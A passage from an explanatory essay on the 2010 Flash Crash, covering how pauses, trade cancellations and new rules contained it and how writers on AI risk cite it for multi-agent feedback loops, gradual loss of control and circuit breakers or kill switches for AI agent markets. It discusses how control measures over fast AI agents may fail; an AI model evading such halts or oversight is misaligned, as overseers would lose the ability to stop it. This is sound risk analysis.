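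Cliff and Northrop wanted governments to build large simulations of the financial system, much as they pay for weather models, to look for possible failures before they happen. Lee and colleagues' simulated market reproduced the general statistical pattern of E-mini prices between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m. on the day of the crash. But simulated traders behave as their programmers assumed they would, and real firms may react to a crash in ways that even they did not expect.

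### Corrections by timescale

The explanations are easier to reconcile if we separate the corrections by how quickly they worked.

| Time needed | Correction in 2010 | What had to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A CME program paused the E-mini | The trigger, the length of the pause and the reopening auction |
| Minutes | Traders checked their data and bought | Spare money, working connections and some idea of what shares were worth |
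| Hours | Exchange staff canceled trades | The power to cancel and a record of each trade |
| Months or years | Regulators wrote new rules and prosecutors charged Sarao | Detailed records of orders and accounts |

Only the trading pause had to be complete in advance, because nobody had time to design or even approve it during the crash. Exchange staff could wait until that evening to choose the 60% threshold for cancelling trades, though traders would have been better off knowing it beforehand. Buyers needed money they had not committed elsewhere, but they did not need instructions.

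People can also make things worse when they improvise within minutes, as Knight Capital's engineers did when their attempted repair spread the fault to more servers.

The slowest corrections came too late to help anyone caught in the crash, but they determined which fast corrections would exist in the next one. The SEC's price bands, approved in 2012, turned a judgment that staff had made in an evening into a limit that a computer applies before each trade. Slow corrections like this have sped up far less than trading has. The SEC (1963) sent Congress its study of the 1962 crash more than 14 months after it, while the final report on the 2010 crash took almost five months.

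Building safeguards in advance means guessing what will go wrong. CME guessed well when it programmed its computers to look for cascades of stop-loss orders. The stock exchanges were less successful, because they had set their market-wide halt to trigger only after a larger fall in the Dow than the one that occurred.

### The 2010 crash in writing on AI risk

Writers on the dangers of AI often cite the 2010 crash because it is a well-documented case in which many automated systems together produced a result that nobody wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold it in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that surpasses human abilities. In the passage, which Grossi includes in notes on the book, prices steady once the automatic halt ends. Bostrom drew two lessons that hold up well. First, sensible people can give a program an instruction that relies on a normally sound assumption, such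 as that heavy trading means plenty of buyers, and the program will keep following the instruction after the assumption fails. Second, safeguards have to be automatic when a failure happens too fast for people to respond.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses the crash as an example of a feedback loop, in which each system's output becomes another's input. Hammond and colleagues argue that competition forces firms to use agents that act faster than their human overseers, and they expect more instability as fast agents spread. They also attribute the huge rise in trading volume that afternoon to high-frequency algorithms. That is doubtful, since high-frequency traders' share of E-mini volume was lower on 6 May than on the three days before.

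Their warning about similarity has better support. If a few AI models make decisions for a vast number of agents, many agents may react to the same signal in the same way at once. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, agents running one model turned a manageable sale into a crash with no attacker involved, while equally fast agents running another model had no effect. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) similarly argues from theory that the risk depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied and tightly linked they are, and on how much supervisors can see. Gong has not yet tested the full framework against data.

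Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, in which society comes to depend on AI step by step until an event triggers disaster. Automated trading did spread over years before failing within minutes, but people kept the power to change the system and rewrote its rules within weeks. Chin acknowledges that the crash caused no deaths and no loss of human autonomy. The crash is better evidence that slow adoption can end in sudden failure than that such a failure will be permanent.

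Others worry about damage outside the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls the crash a "cautionary tale" about letting markets in which AI agents trade with each other form by accident, with open links to the ordinary economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for such markets. A sudden jump in transactions between agents might first trigger higher fees or a limit on how often certain agents can act. If that failed, the system would pause all but essential activity until someone had identified the problem.

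A pause with no fixed end is very different from CME's five-second pause. Agents with urgent business would have a reason to rush it through when a halt seemed near, as investors do in the model of the magnet effect. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not always work on AI agents, and that close supervision is expensive and removes much of the benefit of agents that work alone.

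Suppose thousands of shops use AI agents to order their stock, and a rumor of a shortage leads each agent to double its order. Suppliers' agents mistake the orders for real demand and raise their prices, which seems to confirm the rumor. The 2010 crash involved the same kind of feedback loop, but four things that helped contain it would be missing or much weaker here.

| | US stock and futures markets in 2010 | Shops' ordering agents |
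|---|---|---|
| Halting | An exchange could stop every trade on its own system | Orders go through many websites and private messages |
| Canceling | Staff could reverse a trade by changing records | Suppliers may already have shipped the goods |
| Identifying | Regulators could trace trades to accounts | An agent may look like any other customer |
| Comparing with an outside value | Investors knew roughly what a company was worth | A shop can't easily tell whether the shortage is real |

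On the other hand, deliveries take days, so a supplier who notices a strange wave of orders has time to call a few customers, which nobody could do in the E-mini's last half second. The analogy is strongest where agents act quickly and their actions are hard to undo, such as when they move money or change settings on shared computer systems. A payment company that many agents relied on could refuse new transactions for a while, as an exchange can, but then a fault at that company would affect all of them.

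Some financial markets also lack these protections. When sterling crashed in 2016, no central exchange could halt all trading in the pound, and the pause in futures trading left many firms without a price to follow. For AI agents that deal directly with each other, the sterling crash is probably a closer precedent than the 2010 Flash Crash.
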